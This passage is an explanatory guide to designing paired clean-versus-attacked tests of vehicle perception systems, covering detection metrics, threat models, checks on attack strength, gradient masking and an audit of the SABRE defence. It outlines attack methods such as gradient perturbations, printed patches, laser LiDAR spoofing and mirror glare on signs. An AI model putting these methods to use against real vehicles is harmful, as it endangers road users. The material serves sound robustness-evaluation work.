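# How to test whether an attack degrades a perception system: paired evaluation design

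## Attack-induced errors, ordinary errors and the question a test must answer

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead or that the speed limit is 30 km/h. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and security cameras rely on such software. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene, the sensor signal or the recorded data, chosen to make those statements wrong. But perception systems also make mistakes without an attack, in fog, at dusk, or when a parked van hides half of a cyclist. If a system fails while an attacker's sticker is in view, the sticker may or may not have caused the failure. To find out, a paired evaluation runs the system on each scene with and without the manipulation and compares the two results.

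### What the system puts out, and when it counts as right

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes perception in a vehicle as a pipeline. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Software then filters, synchronises and calibrates the data, and sometimes fuses data from several sensors into one representation. Learned models and hand-written rules find, classify, locate and track objects, and the planning and control software uses the results.

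The form of that result varies. An image classifier returns one label for a whole picture, such as "stop sign". An object detector returns a list in which each entry has a class label, a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle around the object) and usually a confidence score. A depth estimator returns a distance for every pixel. Systems that use vision-language models return text that describes the image or answers a question.

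For a classifier, correctness is simple: accuracy is the share of images that get the right label. For distances the tester has to choose a tolerance (is 21 metres an acceptable answer when the truth is 20?), and for text a rule about which sentences count as correct. Boxes need more machinery, because a predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

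$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect match, and the usual threshold for a correct detection is 0.5. Suppose the true box is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector returns a square of the same size, shifted sideways by 33 pixels. The overlap is 6,700 pixels and the union is 13,300, so the IoU is 0.504 and the detection counts. If the shift is one pixel larger, the IoU drops to 0.493 and the detection no longer counts. Any small change to an image, hostile or harmless, can move a borderline case across the threshold in either direction.

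Once the threshold is fixed, the tester can count correct detections and errors. A true positive is a predicted box that matches a real object, a false positive is a detection with no matching object, and a false negative is an object that the detector missed. The badly shifted box above usually counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the false negative rate as the number of missed objects divided by the number of real objects. It also defines a false positive rate, but the denominator includes true negatives, and nobody can count all the places in an image where there was no object and the detector correctly reported none. False detections per image is easier to interpret.

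The most common summary figure is mean average precision, or mAP. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the user sets the minimum confidence required. Raising that minimum reduces false detections but misses more real objects. Average precision summarises this whole trade-off in one number for one class of object, and in the older convention mAP is the mean over classes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that usage differs, and they define average precision as precision averaged across classes at one fixed IoU threshold, and mAP as the average of that over several thresholds. Two papers that report a "drop in mAP" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

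A bigger limitation of mAP here is that it is computed over a whole dataset. Nguyen and colleagues use the drop in mAP from clean to attacked images to measure an attack's overall effectiveness, which is reasonable for ranking attacks. But the drop does not show which objects the detector missed under attack, or whether it had detected those objects in the clean images.

### Kinds of manipulation

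The oldest kind of attack in the research literature is a small change to pixel values. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image $x$, keeping the size of $\delta$ within a budget $\epsilon$. Under the most common budget, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, and people do not notice the difference if $\epsilon$ is small enough. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error, then changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction in a single step. Stronger methods repeat this step many times. In its digital form, this kind of attack requires the attacker to alter the image between the camera and the model.

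An adversarial patch does not have to be invisible. The attacker changes only a limited area but can change it in any way, so the pattern can be printed and stuck on an object. Gupta and Passerone collect examples: a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used detector; a pattern resembling dirt on the road that steered a lane-centring system to the left; and reflective patches that work only at night, when a car's headlights hit them.

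An attacker can also interfere with the sensor directly, without using a sticker. Lasers aimed at a LiDAR unit can create points where there is nothing or, as in the Physical Removal Attack that Yan and Yin describe, erase the points that come from a real obstacle. Flickering LEDs affect cameras that read out an image row by row, leaving stripes in the picture that people on the spot cannot see. In one of the cheaper demonstrations in Gupta and Passerone's survey, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier misidentified it as an 80 km/h sign.

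Text in the scene is a separate case because a vision-language model can read it. A placard with the right words may change the system's answer without any optimised pattern.

However an attack is carried out, the test has to count the kind of error the attacker wants. Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by aim into vanishing (the system misses a real object), fabrication (it reports an object that does not exist), miscategorisation (it finds the object but mislabels it) and attacks that aim for no specific error. They also list attacks on speed, which flood the detector with spurious boxes until it runs too slowly to be useful. A vanishing attack shows up in the false negative rate and may leave false detections unchanged.

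Several of these manipulations look like things that happen without an attacker, so a wrong output alone does not show whether an attack caused it. Roads get dirty, and trees cast shadows on signs. Researchers have used shadows to attack sign classifiers. Gupta and Passerone report that detectors on KITTI, a standard driving dataset, have significant trouble with bad weather, partly hidden objects and variation in object size, all without an adversary. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes.

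### The causal question

The tester therefore wants to know whether an error under attack would have occurred in the same scene without the manipulation.

Statisticians have a notation for questions of this form, which Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed for experiments. Each case $i$ has two potential outcomes. Write $Y_i(\text{clean})$ for the result in the clean condition and $Y_i(\text{attacked})$ for the result with the manipulation present, and let each equal 1 if the system makes the error in question and 0 if it does not. An attack-induced error is then a case with

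$$Y_i(\text{clean}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_i(\text{attacked}) = 1.$$

If both values are 1, the system fails with or without the attack, so the failure under attack is an ordinary error. The notation also covers cases that are wrong when clean and right when attacked, which do occur.

A "case" can be smaller than a whole image. For missed pedestrians, the natural unit is one pedestrian in one scene. False detections take more care because they don't correspond to a real object, so the tester has to check whether the detector also reported something at the same spot in the clean version.

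Whether a tester can see the outcome both with and without the attack depends on the set-up. It is possible with a deterministic model and a stored image. The tester keeps the original file, adds the perturbation or patch to a copy, and runs the model on both. Nothing else differs, and the model returns the same output for the same input, so the clean run shows what would have happened without the attack. The tester can therefore classify every error under attack as induced or ordinary. Parallel hardware can introduce tiny rounding differences, and running the clean images twice will show whether these change any results.

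A physical test cannot run the system with and without the attack under identical circumstances. Suppose a car drives past a sign with a sticker on it, the crew peels the sticker off, and the car drives past again. By then the sun has moved, the car is on a slightly different line, and the camera captures the sign at slightly different moments. Each pass gives only one of the two outcomes for its exact circumstances. The second pass is used to estimate what would have happened on the first without the sticker, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the passes match.

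If every random setting is held fixed, a simulator can replay the same drive with and without the patch, so testers can observe both outcomes, but only for a simulated scene. Nguyen and colleagues criticize one study of stickers on road signs because its researchers varied the stickers' position, orientation and lighting in simulation but did not check how closely the simulated images matched real ones.

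Many vision-language models sample their answers, so the same image can produce a correct description on one run and a wrong one on the next. A single clean run therefore can't establish what would have happened without the attack. Instead, the tester can run the system repeatedly on the clean and attacked versions of a scene and estimate the error probability for each. If a system misreads a certain sign in 10% of clean runs and 40% of attacked runs, the attack has raised the error rate for that sign by 30 percentage points. This finding is valid even though the tester can't tell whether the attack caused any particular misreading.

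### Why two error rates are not enough

Suppose a deterministic detector misses 15 of 100 pedestrians in clean stored images and 20 of the same 100 in the attacked versions. How many misses did the attack cause?

The answer is not 20, because some of those 20 pedestrians may be among the 15 that the detector misses anyway. The tempting repair is to subtract and report 5. That is not the answer either, or at least it need not be. Let $h$ be the number of pedestrians that the detector finds when clean and misses under attack (harmful flips), $c$ the number that it misses when clean and finds under attack (corrections), and $b$ the number that it misses both times. Then

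$$h + b = 20, \qquad c + b = 15, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h - c = 5.$$

The subtraction gives harmful flips minus corrections, and the two error rates put only loose limits on $h$ itself. If all 15 clean misses persist under attack, there are 5 harmful flips and no corrections. If none persist, there are 20 harmful flips and 15 corrections. If the two sets of misses are statistically unrelated, $b$ is 3, and the attack causes 17 misses and corrects 12. In general, if a share $p_0$ of cases fail in the clean condition and a share $p_1$ fail under attack, the share of attack-induced errors can lie anywhere from $\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0)$ to $\min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0)$. Here the range is 5% to 20%.

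A tester cannot assume that an attack never corrects errors. A patch that disturbs the detector's output may raise a box's IoU from 0.49 to 0.51, or lift a low-confidence detection just over the confidence cut-off. Equal error rates therefore do not prove an attack harmless, because 15 misses in each condition could mean that the attack caused 15 new misses and corrected the 15 original ones.

The 5-point difference is still useful because it measures how much worse the detector performs on average across these scenes when the attack is present. For security it can be the wrong measure, since an attacker is often free to pick the scene. Someone who knows which pedestrians the patch hides will use it on those, and the corrections elsewhere do not reduce that harm. Calculating $h$ requires records that link the clean and attacked results for each pedestrian.

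### Two kinds of error, two kinds of remedy

If most of the 20 misses are ordinary, the sensible response is better training data, better sensors, or a rule that the vehicle slows down in conditions it handles badly. Induced errors require defences that assume an opponent, and those have drawbacks. Adversarial training, for instance, includes attacked examples in the training data, and Yan and Yin report that its original form lowers accuracy on clean data. A team that mistakes ordinary errors for induced ones could therefore choose a defence that causes more ordinary errors.

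Road-vehicle engineering covers ordinary errors and deliberate attacks in separate standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. It explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. The first edition is still current, although ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025. Deliberate attacks fall under SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning, without prescribing particular technology. Glare that makes a camera misread a speed limit is therefore covered by ISO 21448 if it comes from a low sun, and by ISO/SAE 21434 if a person produces it with a mirror.

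Yan and Yin think the division is too neat. They accept that adversarial examples usually count as cybersecurity, but argue that SOTIF work should consider them too, partly because some artificial perturbations can stand in for bad weather or failing sensors in a test. That seems right as advice about finding weaknesses, but testers still need to know which errors an attacker caused.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction within a single article. Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples among the threats. Following this summer's amendments, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028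 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 placed motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I. Products in that section face only the provisions in Article 2(2) rather than the full high-risk regime, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains for machinery, which has just moved there. For cars, requirements like those of Article 15 would have to come through the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

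## Specifying the attacker and checking that the attack is strong enough

The attack used in a paired evaluation limits what the result can show. Choosing an attack starts with a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as part of any claim that a system is secure, because without one nobody can say what result would refute the claim.

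### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

The attacker's goal, such as making the detector miss a pedestrian, determines which errors count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and the code around it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the model but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how any defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs.

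For digital attacks, the budget $\epsilon$ on pixel values usually defines the permitted changes. Physical attacks need a longer description. For example, a threat model for a printed patch might assume that the attacker wants the detector to miss a pedestrian 10 to 40 metres ahead in daylight and has a copy of the detector and its pre-processing code. The attacker may attach one printed panel of up to 40 by 40 centimetres to the pedestrian's clothing before the vehicle arrives. This threat model excludes a patch that works only at 5 metres and a screen displaying a pattern that changes with every frame. An attack outside these limits may still reveal something useful, but it does not refute a claim that the system resists attacks within them.

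How to specify the attacker depends on the purpose of the test. An operator who worries about vandals with a colour printer should test printed patterns, assuming a budget and level of knowledge that vandals could plausibly have. A manufacturer may instead want to know how badly the system can fail within stated limits, whether or not anyone would attack it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs. The manufacturer uses the attack to search for failures, because random testing is poor at finding rare ones: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. The tester therefore grants the attacker full knowledge and the best available search method.

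Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a system that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. That inference seems too strong for a camera on a vehicle. Such a failure shows that the model has a weakness, but only a physical test can show whether a printed object can exploit it.

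### The worst case, and how an attack falls short of it

In slightly different notation, Carlini and colleagues' formula for worst-case robustness is:

$$R(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean input with correct answer $y$, and $f$ is the perception system. The loss $L$ grows as the output gets worse. $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of all altered inputs $z$ within the budget $\epsilon$ of $x$. The formula takes the loss from the most harmful permitted change to each scene, then averages over scenes. If $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the result is the share of scenes in which at least one permitted change produces an error.

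Nobody can find that maximum by trying every change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the attacker may move each one up or down by as much as 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a common budget in research, there are up to $17^{150{,}528}$ altered images. That number has about 185,000 digits. An attack $a$ searches this enormous set and returns one candidate, $a(x)$, for which

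$$L\big(f(a(x)),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f(z),y\big).$$

Sampling error aside, the error rate under any real attack is therefore a lower limit on the worst-case error rate.

Suppose a deterministic detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in stored images, and an attack turns 20 of those 950 detections into misses. The pairing is perfect, so we know the attack caused all 20 of those misses. But a different attack within the same threat model might have caused 900. The detector may be robust or the attack may be weak, and better pairing can't show which. A large effect is easier to interpret, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

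Researchers have often concluded that a system was robust when the attack they tested it with was just weak. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Either can fail for reasons unrelated to the system's robustness. Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes several tests for this, most of which follow from the fact that giving an attacker more options cannot make its best option worse.

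Running an attack for more iterations should never make it cause fewer errors. If PGD with 100 steps causes fewer errors than a single step, the attack contains a mistake or is following useless gradients. If doubling the number of steps causes more errors, the original attack stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions two published evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps.

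Accuracy should not rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The tester can check this by plotting accuracy against budget. The tester can also check accuracy at very large budgets, where its upper limit is known. If each pixel may change by half its full range, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier then gives the same answer every time, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. Any higher accuracy at that budget shows that the attack is failing. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%. For a patch attack, the equivalent extreme is a patch that covers the whole object.

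White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since an attacker who has the model can do everything an outsider can. Some black-box attacks search for a manipulation using only the system's outputs. Others, called transfer attacks, optimise the manipulation on a similar model and then apply it to the real one. If either kind succeeds on scenes where the gradient-based attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading. A simpler check is to compare the optimised attack with random noise within the same budget, since an attack that does worse than noise is broken.

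These comparisons need a result for each scene. Suppose attack A makes the system fail on scenes 1 to 30 out of 100, and attack B on scenes 21 to 50. Each leaves accuracy at 70%, so in a table of averages they look interchangeable. An attacker who picks the better one for each scene succeeds on 50. Let $s(x,a)$ be 1 if the system is correct on scene $x$ under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} s(x,a) = 50\%, \qquad \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s(x,a) = 70\%,$$

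and the first figure is the one to report. (If the system's answers vary between runs, the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary errors, which the statistics have to allow for.)

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist as a pass mark. They say that completely ineffective defences probably exist that satisfy every item.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking means that a system's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though harmful changes exist. Rounding pixel values can cause this because a tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. Randomness can also cause it because the gradient differs from run to run.

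Perception software often includes steps that can weaken an attack not designed for them, even though they were added for reasons unrelated to security. Examples are JPEG compression and the rule many detectors use to discard overlapping boxes. If a tester optimises a patch on the neural network alone and then applies it to the full pipeline, the patch may have little effect. This is a transfer attack, and its failure is weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform against an attacker who accounted for those steps.

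An adaptive attack is designed for the particular system and defence under test. Its designer considers why existing attacks might fail on that system and changes them accordingly, for example by averaging over the system's randomness or by using a smooth approximation of a rounding step during the search. The final result must still be measured on the real system. A reviewer can check whether the attack works with the defence switched off, and whether it works with the randomness fixed. If it fails even then, it probably needs repair. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation that uses only non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

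Pintor and colleagues built automatic warnings for six ways an attack can fail. These cover missing gradients, unstable gradients, attacks that find an error and then discard it, attacks that stop too early, attacks that beat a stand-in model but not the real system, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget. They re-tested seven published defences on 100 inputs each, repairing the attack where the warnings indicated a fault. They also tried AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two loss functions. The table gives the remaining accuracy under each attack.

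| Defence | Original attack | Better of the two AutoPGD runs | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | 75% | 2% | 3% |

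AutoPGD showed, without human help, that four of the seven defenses were weak. Against the other three, it left accuracy well above the level reached with the repaired attack. The gap was largest for JPEG compression, where the researchers could run AutoPGD only as a transfer attack.

One fault was in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries, which returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In a paired evaluation, this bug would hide harmful flips. Pintor and colleagues also ran unbounded attacks on ten images for each of six newer models, and for every model the attack failed on at least two images. They call those models' robustness figures unreliable, which is fair, but a failed attack doesn't show how much lower the true figures are.

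### The SABRE audit

SABRE is a defence that processes each input before passing it to a classifier. The SABRE paper was accepted at a leading conference, the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It reported that SABRE cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Carlini (2024) audited this claim in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

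The published results failed several checks. Reported accuracy was about 92.66% at a perturbation budget of half the pixel range, which is enough to turn every image plain grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the checklist and screenshots of the paper. Accuracy was also higher after 100 steps of PGD than after the single step of the fast gradient sign method. The evaluation included no black-box attacks, no random noise, and no tests with parts of the defence removed.

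The paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, but its authors had not run any. They told Carlini the claim meant that AutoAttack, a fixed package of attacks, succeeded no more often than PGD. The paper also overstated how often attacks succeeded against its baseline, adversarial training, which was the leading rival method. It reported a success rate of over 70% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the correct figure was 11%.

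The cause was an error in the test code, which replaced the gradient of SABRE's processing step with a crude approximation, although the real gradient was available and more useful. Carlini changed one line to restore it. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

SABRE's authors then released three revised versions, and Carlini tested each one:

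- The second version rounded pixel values, and its substitute gradient pointed away from harmful changes. With a better substitute, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image (on a model that Carlini had trained himself) but on only 21% of MNIST digits. That was still worse for the defence than the 13% that earlier work had reported for rounding alone.
- In the third version, rounding made the gradient exactly zero. Apparent accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90%, and it fell to 0% once the attack ignored the rounding during its search.
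- Against the fourth version the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, which is below chance.

A careful reader could have rejected the main result from the tables alone, but finding out why it was wrong required the code. A refusal to release code is therefore a good reason to distrust a robustness claim.

### Ready-made attacks and automated testing

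Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so testers often begin with a package such as AutoAttack. It combines two versions of AutoPGD, FAB, and the black-box Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Its settings are fixed, which removes one chance to tune an attack badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Carlini points out in the SABRE audit that the creators describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

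Even the name of an attack is not enough to judge how strong it was. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. It found the smallest successful change that any of the attacks made to each image, then scored each implementation by how close it came to these smallest changes. A score of 100% means that the implementation matched the smallest change on every image.

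On CIFAR-10, one form of AutoPGD scored 90.9% in its creators' code and 26% in ART, a library of attacks and defences. The ART version restarted the search from five random points instead of one, and reached the benchmark's limit on passes before it could look for smaller changes. Without that limit, the extra restarts might have done no harm, so part of the gap reflects the limit. A library's version can also score higher than the original. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the original AutoPGD scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two ways of measuring the size of a change, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions used different loss functions by default.

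The large-budget check would have caught some of the worst cases, such as an attack in the Foolbox library that succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the size of the change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends auditing an implementation before using it. This can mean running the exact code on a model with known weaknesses first, and recording the library, version and settings with the results.

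Talluri built AUTO-ART to automate the audit. The program looks for gradient masking, then runs attacks under several measures of the size of a change. On ten CIFAR-10 models, accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the most damaging measure than under the one the leaderboard uses. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and needs some caution. Its abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but the results section puts that gap at 11.2. One of the program's three signs of masking is a large average gradient, which a system whose gradient is exactly zero, like SABRE's third version, would not show.

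*WMAttack* (2026) automates the choice of attack against agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Each trial requires a complete run of the agent, so trying every setting is impractical. WMAttack runs a fixed number of trials across different attack types, budgets, step counts and restarts, using the results so far to choose what to try next.

Language models can also write the attacks, and Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well they do it. Their agent broke 75% of 24 defences whose code was simplified and tidy, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research projects. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may well do better. Even so, an automated agent's failure to break a system is only weak evidence that the system is robust.

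AutoAttack and AttackBench were built for image classifiers and for attacks that limit pixel changes. Someone testing a printed patch against a detector can use the same checks, but will usually have to build and validate the attack separately.

### Separate scenes for building and testing the attack

In the worst-case formula, the attacker chooses a new change for every scene. A digital attacker who can see and alter each image can do that, and it is then legitimate to optimise the perturbation on the same image that provides the test result. A printed patch is different because the attacker must fix the pattern before knowing exactly what the camera will record. A patch meant to work across many scenes is called universal. If $x+\delta$ stands for scene $x$ with patch $\delta$ in it, then

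$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the most damage that one patch can do on average across scenes. The right side is the average damage when a separate patch is optimised for each scene, so a test that works this way will overstate what a single printed pattern can achieve.

Testing a universal patch on the scenes used to optimise it also overstates its effect. The optimisation may fit details of those scenes, such as a particular wall behind the pedestrian, that won't recur elsewhere. The tester should therefore optimise on one set of scenes and measure on another. Choosing among several candidate patches needs a third set, because picking the one that performs best on the test scenes would also overstate its effect. The tester should split the data by location or whole drive, because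 consecutive video frames are nearly identical and a random split of frames would put near-copies of the same scene in different sets.

The report should include the attack's effect on both the scenes used to optimise it and new scenes. A patch that works on its own scenes but not on new ones has probably overfitted to a small collection, and an attacker with more footage might do better. If it fails on both, the optimisation may be faulty, and the checks above should be run first. The threat model can also change what counts as a new scene. An attacker who plans to put a sticker on a particular sign may optimise on footage of that sign, but the test should then use new passes recorded on other days.

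The settings of a diagnostic tool should also be chosen on different cases from those used to test it. Talluri chose the threshold for AUTO-ART's masking detector to catch at least 92% of 12 known cases, so its reported detection rate of 92% is weak evidence of how well it would work on other cases.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose a team optimises a patch against version 1 of its detector, and the patch hides 40% of the pedestrians that version 1 finds without it. The team then tests the same patch on version 2, where it hides 8%. The second figure measures only how well a patch made for version 1 transfers, so it does not show that version 2 is five times as robust. A patch made for version 2 might hide 40% there as well. The team can still use the 8% to estimate how much harm existing patches would do after the software update.

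A shared off-the-shelf attack doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, since it may happen to suit one system better. Two rows of Pintor and colleagues' results show how far this can go. With one loss function, AutoPGD left defensive distillation at 99% accuracy and the detector of adversarial inputs at 3%. With the other, it left them at 0% and 68%. The ranking reversed, and after the repairs both stood at 1%. (The researchers were not trying to rank these defences, and their experiments did not all use the same data or budget.)

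A fair comparison uses the same threat model for both systems but adapts the attack to each one separately. The tester should run each attack until further steps add no new errors, because after an equal number of steps one attack may have converged while the other has not. The tester should then score each system on the most damaging attack for each scene.

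## Building pairs that differ only in the manipulation

Any difference between a clean run and its attacked counterpart will look like an effect of the attack, even if something else caused it. For example, a tester might feed the clean image to the detector straight from the dataset, but add a patch to the attacked copy and save it as a new JPEG first. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the two images will differ slightly almost everywhere, including far from the patch. If the detector misses a distant cyclist in the attacked copy, the tester can't tell whether the patch or the compression caused the miss.

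A systematic difference like this, which affects only the attacked runs, is a leak. Leaks need separate checks from noise, which is variation between runs with identical settings, as when a simulated pedestrian takes a slightly different path each time.

### Checking for noise and leaks

To measure noise, the tester runs the unmanipulated scenes twice and counts the results that differ. Suppose the scenes contain 200 pedestrians. Between the two clean runs, 6 pedestrians change from found to missed and 6 from missed to found. Between the first clean run and the attacked run, 26 change from found to missed and 5 from missed to found. The second clean run shows that about 6 pedestrians change from found to missed without an attack, so the attack probably accounts for closer to 20 of the 26.

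The figure to beat is 6 rather than 12, because only half of the clean disagreements are in the harmful direction. If the system gets case $i$ wrong with probability $p_i$ in any clean run, independently of other runs, two clean runs disagree on it with probability

$$2\,p_i\,(1-p_i),$$

and half of that is a change from right to wrong. Borderline cases therefore produce most of the noise: a case with $p_i = 0.5$ disagrees half the time, and one with $p_i = 0.01$ about 2% of the time. Subtracting 6 from 26 is only a rough correction, since the attack also changes what happens to the borderline cases.

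The second clean run should include everything that normally happens between a clean run and an attacked one. If the crew has to stop the car, climb out and fit a sticker before the attacked pass, they should also stop and climb out before the second clean pass. Two clean passes in quick succession will agree more closely than two an hour apart, so they will understate the noise.

To find the JPEG leak, the tester runs the clean images through the attack code with the attack's strength set to zero, which means a perturbation of all zeros or a patch of zero size. Repeating the ordinary clean run won't reveal the leak, because neither run uses that code. The results of the zero-strength run should match the ordinary clean run as closely as two clean runs match each other. If they don't, the code is doing something besides applying the attack. The easiest fix is to use the zero-strength output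 as the clean condition.

What the tester has to hold fixed depends on the setting:

| Setting | Hold fixed | Common leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Source file, cropping, resizing, compression, batch size, software version, prompt | Re-encoding only the attacked copy; pasting the patch after resizing |
| Recorded sequences | Frames, timestamps, starting state of trackers and memory, data-loading code | Attacked frames that linger in the system's memory; separate loading code for edited frames |
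| Simulation | Random seeds, time step, routes, weather, software version, computing load | Extra objects that alter the traffic; an attack that runs on the same processor |
| Physical scenes | Object and camera positions, lighting, exposure, focus, software version | Changes in daylight; always running the clean condition first |

### Stored images

The tester should decode the source file once, apply the manipulation to a copy of the pixel values, and send both versions through the same code for cropping, resizing, compression and inference. The tester can quickly check the pair by subtracting one image from the other just before they enter the model. For a patch attack, the difference should be zero outside the patch, except near its edge, where resizing and compression blend neighbouring pixels.

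The order of adding the patch and resizing the image also matters. Suppose the software shrinks each camera image to a third of its width and height. A 60-by-60-pixel patch in the original image becomes 20 by 20 and loses detail. If the tester instead pastes a sharp 20-by-20 patch into the shrunken image, the model receives a pattern that could not have come from the camera.

Inference on a graphics processor (GPU) may not repeat exactly, even with identical inputs. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone is repeatable, because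 the same program on the same hardware makes the same error if the order stays the same. But a GPU divides the work among many cores, which may finish in a different order each run.

Differences caused by the order of arithmetic operations are usually tiny and matter only in borderline cases. Deep-learning libraries have settings that force a fixed order, but these often slow the computation. Batch size can also affect the order, so the tester should not run the clean images in batches of 32 and the attacked ones singly.

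For vision-language models, both runs must also use exactly the same prompt and sampling settings. A provider that hosts the model may update it during the test, so the tester should alternate clean and attacked queries instead of finishing one condition before starting the other.

Some runs may also produce no answer. *ARIA* (2026) shows this problem in a task other than perception, using a language-model agent to test car infotainment menus. The agent ran each of six scenarios five times under identical conditions, and 25 of the 30 runs gave the most common result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that broke off without a verdict, and very little came from conflicting verdicts. The tester should decide in advance how to count runs that break off. Dropping them would hide an attack that works by making the system break off.

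### Recorded sensor sequences

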